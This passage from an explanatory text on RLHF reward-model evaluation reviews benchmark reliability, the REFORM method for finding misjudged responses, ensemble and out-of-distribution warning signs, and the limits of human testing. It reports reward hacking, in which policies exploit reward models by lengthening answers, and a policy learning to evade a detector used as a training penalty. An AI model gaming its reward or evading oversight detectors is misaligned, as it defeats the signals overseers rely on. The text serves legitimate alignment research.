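The benchmark identified the poor reward models but did not help choose among the rest. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, barely improved the policy. Among the 14 models that scored above 49, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy performance was about −0.7, mainly because the mismatched models scored highly and trained poor policies. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the figures don't show how much a policy would worsen with further training.

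*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its benchmark score. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

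For reward models that write out their reasoning, checking that reasoning may help. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely.

### Searching for misjudged responses

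A benchmark tests every reward model on the same responses, so it can miss the mistakes that policy training would find in a particular model. REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), is designed to search for those mistakes.

1. Train one policy on the human preferences, so that it writes good responses, and another on the same preferences reversed, so that it writes bad ones.
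2. Have the first policy write a response, choosing each token from its five most likely options so as to make the reward low. Have the second do the same but make the reward high. An extra term is meant to keep the text fluent.
3. Keep a good response if it scores below the rejected response in the original pair, and a bad one if it scores above the preferred response.
4. Add the correctly labelled pairs to the training data and train the reward model again from scratch.

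REFORM searches for responses that the reward model scores too low as well as ones it scores too high. In one example, a user asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The search produced a rambling, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56, while a response suggesting dirt or cat litter scored 0.73. Ordinary policy training wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it steers the policy away from low-scoring responses.

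Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search only to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicted best, which they expected to influence training most. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and another from 73,907 to 81,297. Held-out accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. These drops amount to three and nine answers out of 512, which is within the noise. The researchers also tested the models on responses that they had padded or in which they had repeated, misspelt or capitalised harmful words. The new reward models held up better on average, but slightly worse on capitals. Training them from scratch was important, because fine-tuning the old model on only the new pairs cut its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing.

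No person labelled the new responses. The method assumes that a policy trained on the preferences writes good responses, so it can't detect mistakes in the preferences. If judges prefer flattery, the policy will flatter too, and the method will treat its responses as good. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search can't generate every failure, so finding none is only weak evidence that a reward model is sound.

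### Warning signs during use

Some signs that a reward may be unreliable can be checked while the reward model is in use, without collecting new judgments. The most common is disagreement within an ensemble. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained the same way disagreed about the same responses. Ten separate copies would have taken about 90 GB of storage, so the researchers shared one network among ten small scoring layers, which took 9.3 GB. However, any blind spot in the shared network affects all ten scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) avoids an ensemble by having one model predict a range of rewards for each response. A wide range warns that the reward may be unreliable.

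Another approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and even more on unfamiliar responses, which were also generally easier to detect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the policy's internal activations differed clearly between normal responses and ones that exploited the reward model, though the published illustration compares only eight of each.

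All these signals miss mistakes on familiar-looking inputs. For example, if every network has learned to reward red boxes instead of large ones, they will agree about a small red box even though they are all wrong. A detector that checks one step at a time would also miss a bad route made of familiar steps.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose the reward model badly misjudges one response in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of these errors but also flags 5% of the other responses. Only about one flagged response in 57 is a real error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests handing unfamiliar cases to a human operator. This is practical only if there are few enough cases to review and the agent can safely wait. Using the detector's output as a penalty during training avoids the wait, but the policy may learn to evade the detector, as happened with Tien and colleagues'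 classifier.

### What passing every test would establish

If a single-pass policy passes all these tests, and well-informed judges clearly prefer its behaviour to the reference policy's in 300 new episodes, there is good evidence that it is better than the reference in that environment and by those judges' standards. This evidence holds even if the reward model is poor, because the judges assessed the policy itself.

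A test of 300 episodes is much less informative about rare failures. If none of the episodes goes badly wrong, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but a policy run 100,000 times could still fail up to 1,000 times. The test also doesn't show whether the reward model scored a better behaviour so low that the policy didn't learn it. A developer can check for this only with examples of good behaviour from another source, such as a demonstration or a differently trained policy.

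The result also applies only to the policy and environment tested. It doesn't carry over to a new agent trained on the same reward model, to the same policy after further training, or to a robot whose floor has become icy. If the developer tests 20 policies and keeps the best, its score will be partly luck, so it needs another test on new episodes. A developer who responds to a failure by adding the misjudged clips to the training data has started a second pass. That also requires a test on new episodes, because the old clips can no longer show how the reward model handles behaviour it hasn't seen.
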